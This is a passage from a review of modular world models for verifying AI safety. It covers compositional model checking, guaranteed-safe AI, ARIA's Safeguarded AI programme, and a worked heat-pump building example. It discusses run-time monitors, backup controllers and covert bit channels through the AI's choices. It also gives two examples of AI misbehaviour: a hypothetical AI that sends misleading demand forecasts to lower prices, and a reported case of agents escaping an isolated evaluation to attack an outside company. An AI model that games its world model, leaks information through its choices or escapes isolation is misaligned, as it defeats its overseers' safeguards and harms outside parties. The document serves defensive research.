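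In a modular system, ordinary engineering work causes such shifts. A new controller steers the system into different states, so its neighbours receive different inputs. A deterministic contract still holds as long as these inputs satisfy its assumption, but engineers generally have to measure a statistical contract again after every replacement, which removes one of the main reasons for using contracts.

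### Simulating a journey in pieces

Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a system meets a specification by running many simulations. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, divide the environment instead of the system. They simulate a self-driving car separately on four kinds of road (straight, intersection, roundabout and curve), then calculate the result for a whole journey made of them.

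The pieces have to fit together in two respects, and the first is the history that the specification depends on. If the specification forbids more than one near-stop, a small automaton counts each car's near-stops so far, and the method passes the proportion of cars at each count on to the next road.

The other is the physical state. Suppose half the cars in the intersection simulations arrive fast, and a fast car passes with probability 0.5 and a slow one with 0.9, which gives 0.7 on average. If only 30% of cars leave the straight road fast, reweighting the simulations gives the correct figure, $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.78$. Pomalapally and colleagues estimate such weights from the simulated speeds and positions. The calculation is valid if the car's controller depends only on the current state and the states at the end of one road overlap with the starting states used for the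 next. The published formula for the proportions divides by the number of runs that end in a given automaton state, but it should divide by the number of all runs.

They tested seven journeys against four specifications, using 1,000 simulations per kind of road, and compared the results with 1,000 simulations of each whole journey. The 28 pairs of estimates differed by 0.039 on average. The largest difference was 0.116, and the others were at most about 0.08. Chance explains only part of these differences, since the standard error of a frequency from 1,000 runs is at most 0.016.

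For safety, the direction of the errors matters more than their size. On the two safety requirements, the compositional method gave a higher probability of safety than plain simulation in 9 of 10 cases, across the five journeys with a fixed order of roads. This is probably because cars that have just left an intersection behave differently from cars that start on a straight road, and the weights did not capture the difference. For example, adding a second straight road after an intersection lowered the measured probability of at most one near-stop from 0.665 to 0.600, but the calculated one only from 0.671 to 0.670. The weights also come from a density estimate that is exact only in the limit of many samples, so the confidence interval for plain simulation does not apply to the combined result.

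When each method ran for 15 minutes, the compositional method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average, and its estimates were 0.029 from their own long-run values, compared with 0.039 for the other method. But it simulated the four kinds of road in parallel, for 15 minutes each. When Pomalapally and colleagues gave both methods the same total computing time, the deviations were 0.038 and 0.039, so splitting a single journey saved almost no computing time. The compositional method saves time when there are many journeys to analyse, because one set of simulations of the four kinds of road can be reused for every journey built from them.

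## What modular world models for AI have been proposed or built?

The models in the earlier sections describe tanks, aircraft, power grids and roads, and an engineer wrote or fitted each one for a single purpose. A world model for a general AI system would have to be much larger. Researchers have proposed building such models from parts, worked out some of the mathematics for joining the parts, and tested a few small models by computer.

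### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to combine an AI system with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

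If an AI system ran the heating of the thousand-room building, the world model would be the building's thermal model together with the range of possible weather. The specification would be the server room's limit of 24 degrees, and a reachability tool could be the verifier. The certificate can be a proof, a proved bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation. The verifier can check the AI system's outputs, so nobody has to understand how the system works inside.

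The world model has to predict what would follow from any output of the AI system, in enough detail to express the specification. It should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. It also has to represent uncertainty, with probabilities where there is a basis for them and with sets of possibilities where there is none. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using sets for people, so the model would list the behaviours a person might show without assigning them probabilities, as the thermostat model does with the weather.

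They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
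| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

A sound abstraction can match whatever the real system does next, as in the simulation relation that automata tools search for, but with probabilities.

Composition appears mainly at level 4, where it would reduce computation. Approximate models would serve as modules of one another, as when physics treats a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. This stacks descriptions of the same thing in different amounts of detail, so it resembles model order reduction more than contracts. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow one system to mix levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Those models describe different things that interact, so contracts are the appropriate way to join them.

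Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately by arguing that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That is plausible, but the model inside such a system might be unreadable to people and too large for a verifier. They also reply that a guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If the chance of a model error at each step, given that the model has been right so far, is at most $\varepsilon$, then a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is 37% for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 1000$. If $\varepsilon$ limits only the unconditional chance of an error at each step, the guarantee drops to the union bound, $1 - n\varepsilon$, which is 0 in this example.

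### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding mathematics and software that such a scheme would need. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple and has a budget of £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its founders also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

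ARIA has since changed the plan. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw less value in paying a dedicated team to develop machine-learning capabilities that would probably appear anyway. ARIA cancelled that work and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and runs until the end of 2027.

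Its theory projects seek one mathematical framework in which people and AI agents can write, combine and refine many kinds of model. It should cover differential equations, hybrid automata, random processes and neural networks, with state spaces that can be infinite or even infinite-dimensional. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the foundation of SQL databases. The projects plan to produce exact definitions of the modelling languages, operators for joining models, and a library of theorems about composition. The software would store certificates next to the models they certify. AI agents would find the certificates, which is the hard part, and a small trusted program would check them.

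The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate in the 2025 interview was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. Cybersecurity mostly involves discrete software, so the first applications will probably do little to test the hybrid part of the framework.

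### What category theory would add

Ammann is betting that category theory can provide the common framework. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, they combine into a single arrow, and when several arrows combine, it doesn't matter which pair is combined first. For systems, the objects can be interfaces and the arrows ways of wiring components together. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) describes joining two models as gluing together the elements they share. If a boiler model and a radiator model both contain the water temperature, the joined model contains it once.

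Categorical rules are appealing in practice because one proof can cover many kinds of system. Researchers proved the joining rules in the earlier sections separately for differential equations, systems that jump, programs in differential dynamic logic and random inputs. A categorical rule leaves open whether a "change of state" is a next state, a set of possible next states, a probability distribution or a rate of change.

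The project list in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, contains 22 theory projects, 15 of them marked active. Those closest to modular world models include:

- *Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI*, led by David Jaz Myers;
- *Doubly Categorical Systems Logic*, led by Matteo Capucci;
- *A Computational Mechanics Approach to World Models via Multi-Scale Compositional Abstractions*, led by Fernando Rosas;
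- *Event Structures as World Models*, led by Alex Kavvos.

With ARIA funding, Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, worked out a categorical version of contracts. In the basic case, a component's next state $u(s,i)$ depends on its state $s$ and input $i$, and its output $v(s)$ depends on the state alone. The component satisfies a contract with assumption $\alpha$ and guarantee $\gamma$ if there is a condition $\varphi$ on its states such that

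$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

Good states then lead to good states while the inputs meet the assumption, and good states produce only guaranteed outputs.

Capucci and Myers prove that components can be joined if their wiring diagram passes much the same compatibility check as in the earlier composition theorems. Feedback loops are sound because an input affects only the next state, which acts like the delay in the earlier loops. Under their second rule, which covers abstraction, a larger machine satisfies a contract if a simpler machine reproduces its behaviour exactly and satisfies the corresponding contract. The framework therefore covers both splitting a model and replacing it with a simpler one, but the replacement rule does not allow for the approximation errors of balanced truncation.

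For differential equations, they replace $\varphi$ with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and shrinks unless inputs push it up. Joining components uses up part of the shrinkage, and the proof works only if enough is left. Consider the chain

$$x_1' = -x_1 + w, \qquad x_2' = -x_2 + 2x_1.$$

If we measure the components by $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, each shrinks when its input is zero. But the first component adds up to $4x_1^2$ to the second while shrinking by only $x_1^2$ itself, so these bounds don't rule out growth in the sum, and the proof fails. With $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2/8$, the coupling cancels only half of the first component's shrinkage, and $V' \le w^2 - V/2$. A disturbance of at most 1 then keeps $V$ below 2 if the chain starts at rest. Someone has to find the weight 1/8, and if the components form a loop, there may be no weight that works. For two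 linear components that feed each other, this method again requires the small-gain condition.

Their example of a chain swaps two indices in this condition, which should require the first component's guarantee to cover the second's assumption. More significantly, their general construction did not cover Lyapunov functions, so they built that case separately. A hybrid system, which mixes discrete steps and continuous flows, would probably need further work. The paper is purely mathematical, and the authors leave implementation for later.

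### World models written as programs

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write the world model as a program that computes the next state from the current state and an action. The method is for worlds whose state is a set of named variables, such as queue lengths or prices, and whose rules a person can state in words for the language model to turn into code. Their software, OpenWorld, accepts the code if it has the required form and runs in an isolated environment without breaking declared invariants on a set of test cases. A second language model can also review the code.

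"Verified" therefore means much less here than in the earlier sections. An inventory program that subtracts one item per order, however large the order, could pass the test if it never lets the stock go negative. Schwoebel and colleagues make the same point using code written by a weak language model with 3 billion parameters. The checks accepted every program, although none followed the rules in every case.

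With better code, the approach worked well in three small worlds with hand-written correct rules: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a triage queue. The accepted programs predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly, while a language model that predicted one step at a time got none of them right. A step-by-step predictor that is wrong on one step in ten completes 20 steps without an error only about 12% of the time, whereas a correct program makes no errors however many steps it runs.

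The method's main purpose is to produce training data for language models. Schwoebel and colleagues write and check each world separately, so a hundred worlds do not form a modular model of one large world. The method also leaves out perception, such as working out the length of a queue from a camera image.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes world models that an agent would keep and extend across many tasks. They would contain verified fragments, such as local controllers, that the agent could combine into new behaviour. In an unfamiliar place, a language model would write a small program describing the surroundings, and a model checker would test it against the specification and return any counterexamples for the next revision.

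The proposal also includes a running estimate of where the model is reliable. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the route is safe, but the robot has never observed the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The proposal is a research agenda with no experiments. Delgrange expects difficulties with inconsistent programs, slow verification and errors that grow as the model drifts from reality.

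### Certifying some of an agent's predictions

An agent's choices can reveal the predictions of a world model that nobody wrote down. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test single transitions, meaning the probability $p$ that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability $p$. The tester offers the robot a choice between two goals, exactly $r$ successes in $n$ pushes or exactly $r+1$. A robot that knows $p$ picks the likelier goal, which is $r+1$ as long as $r+1 < p(n+1)$, so the value of $r$ at which it switches to the lower goal gives an estimate of $p$. With nine pushes and $p = 0.73$, the robot switches at $r = 7$, and the method estimates $p$ as $7.5/10 = 0.75$.

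Real agents are not perfect. If the agent's chance of success on these goals is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

For $n = 100$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $p = 0.5$, the limit is about 0.008. The estimate comes from the agent's choices alone, but the algorithm certifies a transition only if the true $p$ lies in the range that those choices imply. The tester must therefore already know $p$ or have a good estimate from a simulator or past data. This means the method checks an agent against a trusted model of the world and cannot replace that model.

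Lu and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent of the kind they study will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long chain of goals, so no such agent can perform well on every goal. On transitions where an agent performs badly, its behaviour is also compatible with a wrong model of the world, so behaviour alone cannot show what the agent believes about those transitions.

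In the experiments, ten agents learned a random world with 20 states and 5 actions from 4,000 samples each. The average error on certified transitions fell as $n$ grew, while the error on uncertified ones stayed high. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when Lu and colleagues placed both at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the task used objects at uncertified ones.

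The "pieces" are single steps from one state to another, which the method chains into a plan. In the contract theories, the pieces are components that run at the same time. The difference matters for large systems, because the number of joint states multiplies with each added component, as the number of joint modes does, and this method would examine the transitions between those states one by one.

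### Proposals, theories and working systems

Only the last two rows of the table involve software that someone has run. The rules for joining components are in the row above them.

| Work | Status | What was checked | Against what | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues | proposal | nothing yet | – | – |
| Delgrange | proposal | nothing yet | – | – |
| Capucci and Myers | theory | rules for joining and abstracting contracts | mathematical proof | any number of components, on paper |
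| Lu and colleagues | theory with a small prototype | an agent's implied transition probabilities | the true probabilities | 20 and 625 states |
| Schwoebel and colleagues | working system | programs that compute the next state | declared invariants on test cases, and hand-written rules in the experiments | three small worlds, runs of 20 steps |

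## Could such a world model be verified piece by piece?

"Verified" can mean that an AI system meets its specification inside the world model, which is shown by a deductive proof that a small program can check. It can also mean that each module of the model covers everything the matching part of the real world can do, which requires evidence such as measurements and inspections.

To see how the claims fit together, treat each module as a set of behaviours $M_i$, as contract theory does. Let $K$ be the behaviours that the AI system's program allows and $S$ those that the specification accepts. A verifier proves

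$$M_1 \cap M_2 \cap \dots \cap M_n \cap K \subseteq S.$$

This protects people only if the actual behaviour lies in every $M_i$. If it falls outside even one of them, the formula is still true but does not apply to what happened.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the difference with the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers proved that bugs would not cause the onboard software to fail, but nobody proved anything about the landing. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80%.

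### A building on a shared feeder

Consider an invented building with 40 flats, each with a heat pump that draws 1 kilowatt. A flat follows the same equations as the room with the thermostat, with 2 degrees an hour of heating while its pump runs, in the same weather (5 to 15 degrees). Every quarter of an hour, an AI system chooses which pumps run, and it tries to keep the electricity bill low. The building shares a feeder, the cable from the local transformer, with 20 houses. If the total current is $i$ amperes, the voltage at the building is

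$$V = 240 - 0.1\,i.$$

The specification requires every flat to stay between 18 and 22 degrees and the voltage to stay at or above 215 volts. The AI also has an internet connection, which it uses to download weather forecasts and prices and to send the electricity supplier a forecast of the building's demand.

The case for verifying such a system piece by piece rests on five premises:

1. The environment splits into modules with narrow interfaces.
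2. Each module has a sound contract, which covers everything the real part can do.
3. The contracts close around every loop.
4. The specification concerns only signals at the interfaces.
5. The AI's own actions leave the split valid.

If all five hold, the rules for joining contracts turn proofs about the modules into a proof about the whole building.

### Heat and electricity

The physical parts come closest to meeting these conditions. The feeder exchanges only current and voltage with everything else. The thermal model receives the weather and the pumps' on/off signals, and returns the temperatures. A detailed version with walls and floors might have thousands of variables, but the pumps change only its input, not its matrix $A$. The building is therefore a single linear system whatever the pumps do, so a reduced model's peak error bound doesn't grow as it can when a system's equations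 change.

The electrical part contains a loop. Heat pumps with electronic controls draw constant power, so they take more current when the voltage falls, and the extra current lowers the voltage further. Suppose the pumps and the houses all behave this way and together draw at most 50 kilowatts. Their contract assumes at least 215 volts and guarantees at most $50{,}000/215 \approx 233$ amperes. The feeder's contract assumes at most 233 amperes and guarantees at least $240 - 23.3 = 216.7$ volts, which is 1.7 volts more than the first contract assumes. The circular argument is sound because the electronics take a moment to adjust, so the current limit still holds for a moment after any drop in voltage. The proof must also start from a normal voltage, because the equations have a second solution at about 23 volts.

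At exactly 215 volts the feeder carries 250 amperes, or 53.75 kilowatts, so that is the most power the specification permits. The 50 kilowatts in the proof consist of 22 for the houses and 28 for the pumps. When it is 5 degrees outside, a flat needs its pump 65% of the time to hold 18 degrees, so the 40 flats need an average of 26 pumps running. A limit of 28 is enough if the AI heats the coldest flats first.

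All of this is deduced from the feeder's resistance, 0.1 ohms. If a joint corrodes and the resistance rises to 0.15 ohms, the same 50-kilowatt load lowers the voltage to about 203 volts, even though every step of the proof is still correct. An electrician can easily measure the resistance, but someone has to keep measuring it.

### Tenants and neighbours

Opening a window triples the flat's rate of heat loss, which changes the equations, so 40 windows that can each be open or closed give about a trillion joint modes. We can avoid these modes by keeping the linear model and treating an open window as an unknown extra loss of up to 3.4 degrees an hour, which is sound but loose.

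The larger difficulty is what to assume about the tenants. If they may do anything, no schedule meets the specification, because a flat with an open window settles at 11.7 degrees on the coldest day even if its pump never stops. If nobody leaves a window open for more than 15 minutes, a flat that starts at 19 degrees with its pump running loses only about half a degree. Even with this limit, if all 40 tenants open their windows at once, 12 flats get no heating and fall just below 18. The contract therefore also needs a limit on how many windows are open together, and no law of physics guarantees that tenants will keep to either limit.

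For a large group, a statistical bound can replace the worst-case bound. Suppose each of the 20 houses always draws half a kilowatt and runs a 3-kilowatt kettle 5% of the time. The limit of 22 kilowatts allows four kettles at once. If the households act independently, five or more kettles run at once about 0.26% of the time, or roughly four minutes a day. But if a football match ends and ten households make tea at the same time, the houses draw 40 kilowatts, and with 28 pumps running the voltage falls to about 207 volts.

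Nora Ammann accepts this limit in her defense of guaranteed safe AI, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She thinks the approach is well suited to electrical grids and supply chains, but less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their actions.

People also adapt to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, which could invalidate a safety record from earlier test drives. The tenants might learn that the AI always heats the coldest flats first, so they would lose little warmth by leaving a window open. Measurements of how long they left windows open under the old thermostats would then be out of date.

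If the AI can also write to the tenants, the interface includes every effect its messages can have on them. A commenter on Ammann's response asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, but added that nobody knows a good value for that number. If the AI can only choose from four fixed notices, such as "please close your window", each message carries only two bits and an engineer can consider every notice separately, which is impossible with free text.

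### The software network

The internet connection does not have a narrow interface. A commenter on Dickson's essay, who favours proofs about software, explains that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because the property concerns the program itself. It is much harder to prove that the program never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a remote database server. The proof would have to include the code of every system the program might contact, and the specification would have to describe every way those systems can go wrong. This is difficult even though software can be known more exactly than anything else in the environment.

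A contract that allows everything connected to the network to do anything is sound, but no proof of the network's safety can succeed with it. Leaving the outside computers out of the specification makes a proof possible, but that proof does not cover harm to them.

The practical remedy is to narrow the connection. A gateway could let weather and price files in and only the choice of pumps out. A simple controller inside the building could override the AI whenever a flat comes close to a limit, so even a false forecast could not violate the temperature requirement. The gateway is a small program, and proofs about programs are the part of formal verification that Dickson expects to keep working.

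Even the choice of pumps can carry a message. There are about 5.6 billion ways to pick 28 flats out of 40, so each decision can carry up to 32 bits, or about 3,100 bits a day, to anyone who can read the electricity meters. This hardly matters for a heating system, but it could for a more capable AI. Ammann suggests accepting a plan only with a proof that it is the one correct solution. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where requiring a unique solution is impractical, the designers can limit the number of choices. If a fixed rule selects the coldest flats and the AI decides only how many pumps run, from 0 to 28, each decision carries fewer than 5 bits.

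### Requirements that no interface carries

The specification can refer directly to the temperature of a flat and the voltage of the feeder because modules already exchange these signals. A water pipe inside an outer wall may burst if it freezes, but its temperature affects the flats very little. Balanced truncation would therefore probably remove that temperature from the model unless the designers think to list it as an output.

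Learned world models can drop such variables without anyone deciding to. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information sufficient for the task from information sufficient for safety. Some models predict only what helps them earn reward. Such a model can represent two situations identically even though one contains a hazard and calls for a different action.

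Other requirements concern things that are not signals in any module. The requirement that no tenant falls ill from the cold, for example, depends on the tenants' age, health and clothing. Dickson gives the harder case of a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. Its designers cannot know where a reply will end up, so they cannot tell whose minds the world model would have to represent.

Ammann replies that a specification does not have to capture everything people care about. It can define a conservatively drawn region of states that the system must avoid, as the 18-degree limit does for the tenants' health. The link between 18 degrees and illness is a medical question that has to be settled by evidence, not by the proof. This works well for the flats, but nobody has proposed such a region for misinformation.

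### Couplings the model leaves out

The contract for the houses does not mention the AI. It assumes that the houses draw at most 22 kilowatts whatever the building does. Suppose an engineer took that figure from a year of measurements in which ordinary thermostats ran the pumps. The measurements are good evidence about the houses under those conditions, but the AI may do things that the thermostats never did.

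For example, the AI may discover by trial and error that a low demand forecast for midnight tends to lower the midnight price. It starts sending low forecasts and then runs all 28 pumps at midnight, because electricity is cheap. Four of the houses have 7-kilowatt car chargers that start automatically when the price drops. The houses then draw 38 kilowatts, the total reaches 66 kilowatts, and the voltage falls to about 208 volts. The plan still meets the specification in the model, because the model contains no path from the forecast to the chargers. The AI could find this plan just by searching for cheaper ones, without intending any harm.

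An undeclared coupling is a real-world influence that is missing from the connections between the model's modules. It can mislead a verifier even when no AI is searching for better plans. Pomalapally and colleagues trace the largest error in their split simulations of driving to such an influence, which arises because a car on a whole journey enters each road in the state in which it left the last one.

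An optimising agent makes such errors more likely to matter because, as Wang and colleagues point out, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the model's predictions of the lowest voltage have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 volt. For a randomly chosen schedule, the prediction is at least 3 volts too high about once in 740 cases. If the AI picks the schedule with the highest prediction from 1,000 equally good ones with independent errors, that prediction is on average 3.2 volts too high. A statistical guarantee from randomly chosen schedules therefore fails for the schedules the AI chooses.

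A worst-case bound does not have this weakness, because it holds for every schedule, including the chosen one. But it covers only the couplings in the model. The midnight plan violates the 22-kilowatt assumption, so the worst-case proof about the voltage no longer applies.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the problem to be general because the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations, so they write that safety arguments should assume a shift away from past data. The assumption that agents are isolated can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation reached outside systems and coordinated a multi-day attack on the company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A proof that treated those agents as unconnected modules would have been correct for its model but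 would not have applied to the actual agents.

An AI that helps write the modules of its own world model could also leave out a coupling, by mistake or on purpose. Ammann therefore wants narrow AI tools to assist human experts, and models that people can audit in full. Testing the AI's own beliefs is not a substitute, because the method of Lu and colleagues needs the true probabilities as input.

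### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

If nobody can prove an assumption, a run-time monitor can at least check it. The monitor compares measurements with what the contracts allow and switches to a simpler backup when they disagree. In ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann describes certifying the main controller, monitor and backup as one system.

| Assumption | What can check it | What the backup can do |
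|---|---|---|
| The outside temperature is at least 5 degrees | A thermometer | Lower the target temperatures |
| The houses draw at most 22 kilowatts | A current meter at the transformer | Switch off some pumps |
| The feeder's resistance is at most 0.1 ohm | Voltage and current together | Allow fewer pumps until a repair |
| No window stays open for more than 15 minutes | A contact sensor on each window | Alert the tenant and exempt the flat |
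| The AI's forecasts do not affect the houses | Only the current meter, after the effect | Switch off some pumps |
| The AI's requests harm no outside computer | Nothing in the building | Nothing |

When the car chargers start, the meter shows 38 kilowatts. The backup has to cut the number of running pumps from 28 to 15, which brings the total to 53 kilowatts. If the pumps take turns, 15 at a time, the average flat cools from 19 to 18 degrees in about 100 minutes at the coldest outside temperature. The backup therefore delays a violation but cannot satisfy both parts of the specification if the chargers run for four hours, so the designers have to decide in advance which part it may violate.

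This arrangement also makes the main proof easier. In the black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann's response describes, the verifier only checks that the system stays, over the next step or two, in states from which the backup can recover. It doesn't have to prove that the AI's plan is safe indefinitely. In the building, a flat at 19 degrees takes 44 minutes to cool to 18 without heating, so a plan that keeps every flat at 19 or above always leaves 44 minutes in which the backup can run or stop the pumps freely. Dickson objects that guarantees may hold only over short periods, but a short period is enough for designs of this kind.

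A monitor reacts only after an assumption has failed. If the pumps take ten seconds to stop, the voltage stays near 208 volts for that long. The specification must either tolerate short dips or include a margin for the delay. With no tolerance, the AI could never run more than 15 pumps, in case the chargers started, and the flats would be too cold.

The method cannot handle the case in the last row of the table. An attack on a distant server leaves the building's temperatures and currents unchanged, so no sensor in the building can detect it.

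### The dispute over guarantees

Dickson argues mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that our models of physics, biology and society are too rough for proofs about them to hold in the world. He points out that autonomous cars still have no formal guarantee against crashing, despite large investments. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas the leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes. He also doubts that anyone could measure a body's starting state in enough detail.

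Ammann replies that a sound over-approximation is enough, even for the virus. One would reject the virus if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, though this check would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Dickson's demand for a complete simulation is therefore too strong, but Ammann's check remains a proposal, and its soundness depends on knowing every way a virus can cause harm.

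Conservative modules reduce performance, and even a modest margin in one module can make the specification impossible to meet. If the engineers allow for ageing by using 0.12 ohms in the proof instead of 0.1, the permitted total falls to 44.8 kilowatts. That is enough for only 22 pumps, and the flats need 26 on the coldest day.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that useful conservative models are possible outside simple cases. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. In a comment on Ammann's response, he calls the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible" and says he would rather see a demonstration project than more papers. He likes run-time monitoring but considers it pointless for anyone who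 believes they already have a guarantee.

That last objection is right about unconditional guarantees, but a proof under assumptions needs a monitor to check whether the proof currently applies. His broader doubt is well founded for people and open networks but too sweeping for heat and electricity, where engineers have useful bounds. He also complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible and the dangers of general AI to show that it is important. The heating example supports this complaint, since its easy modules are the ones least affected by how capable the AI is.

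Steve Omohundro, who has argued alongside Max Tegmark for provably safe AI, gives a different reply in the discussion of Dickson's essay. He says engineers need not verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. The gateway and the fixed menu of notices are small examples. He adds that physics already has complete equations for everyday matter. Another participant objects that engineers rarely derive their models from those equations. They fit a different approximation for each purpose and overbuild to damp whatever it misses. This objection matters more than the equations for verification by parts, because engineers would measure the 0.1 in the building's heat loss rather than derive it from quantum theory, and the contract would be only as accurate as that measurement.

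The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects it to speed up proofs but not the modelling, at least until AI is already dangerous. Ammann expects tools that suggest parts of a model and search for counterexamples. In her 2026 thesis for ARIA, she accepts part of his point, writing that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Faster provers shorten the deduction, but physical parameters such as a feeder's resistance still have to be measured.

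Dickson's remaining objection is that people can't easily tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. These could show that the gateway runs the verified program but would not reveal a corroded joint, so the inspections Dickson asks for are still necessary.

### Which environments qualify

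| Environment | Can it be verified piece by piece? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, electricity and simple machines, with an AI that acts through a few fixed controls | Yes, today | Measured limits with enough margin, repeated inspections, and models small enough for the tools |
| Large groups of people, or sensors that rely on neural networks | Conditionally | Behaviour that still resembles the test data, and a backup that can act in time |
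| Equipment whose surroundings respond to the AI's choices | Conditionally | A model that includes the response, or a monitor that detects it early enough |
| Individual people with whom the AI can communicate freely | No known method | – |
| Open software networks and other adaptive AI systems | No known method | – |

The physical systems in the first row can be verified piece by piece only at limited scale. Proofs about separate hybrid components have so far combined only two or three, and the largest networks with automatically computed contracts had linear, very weakly coupled parts. Verifying a town's heating network would therefore be a research project even if its equations were known.

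If a system spans several rows, the answer for its weakest part applies to the whole system. No known method works for the heating AI while it has an internet connection and can send free-form text messages. With a gateway, a menu of fixed notices, a meter at the transformer and a backup, it moves up to the conditional rows. It can reach the first row only if the tenants and the houses cannot break the assumptions, for example because a limiter on each house's supply caps it at 22 kilowatts and the temperature requirement applies only to flats with closed windows.

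Each of these changes makes the AI less useful or restricts somebody else. The loss is small in a building, but an AI system whose value lies in writing to people and using the internet would lose most of that value.
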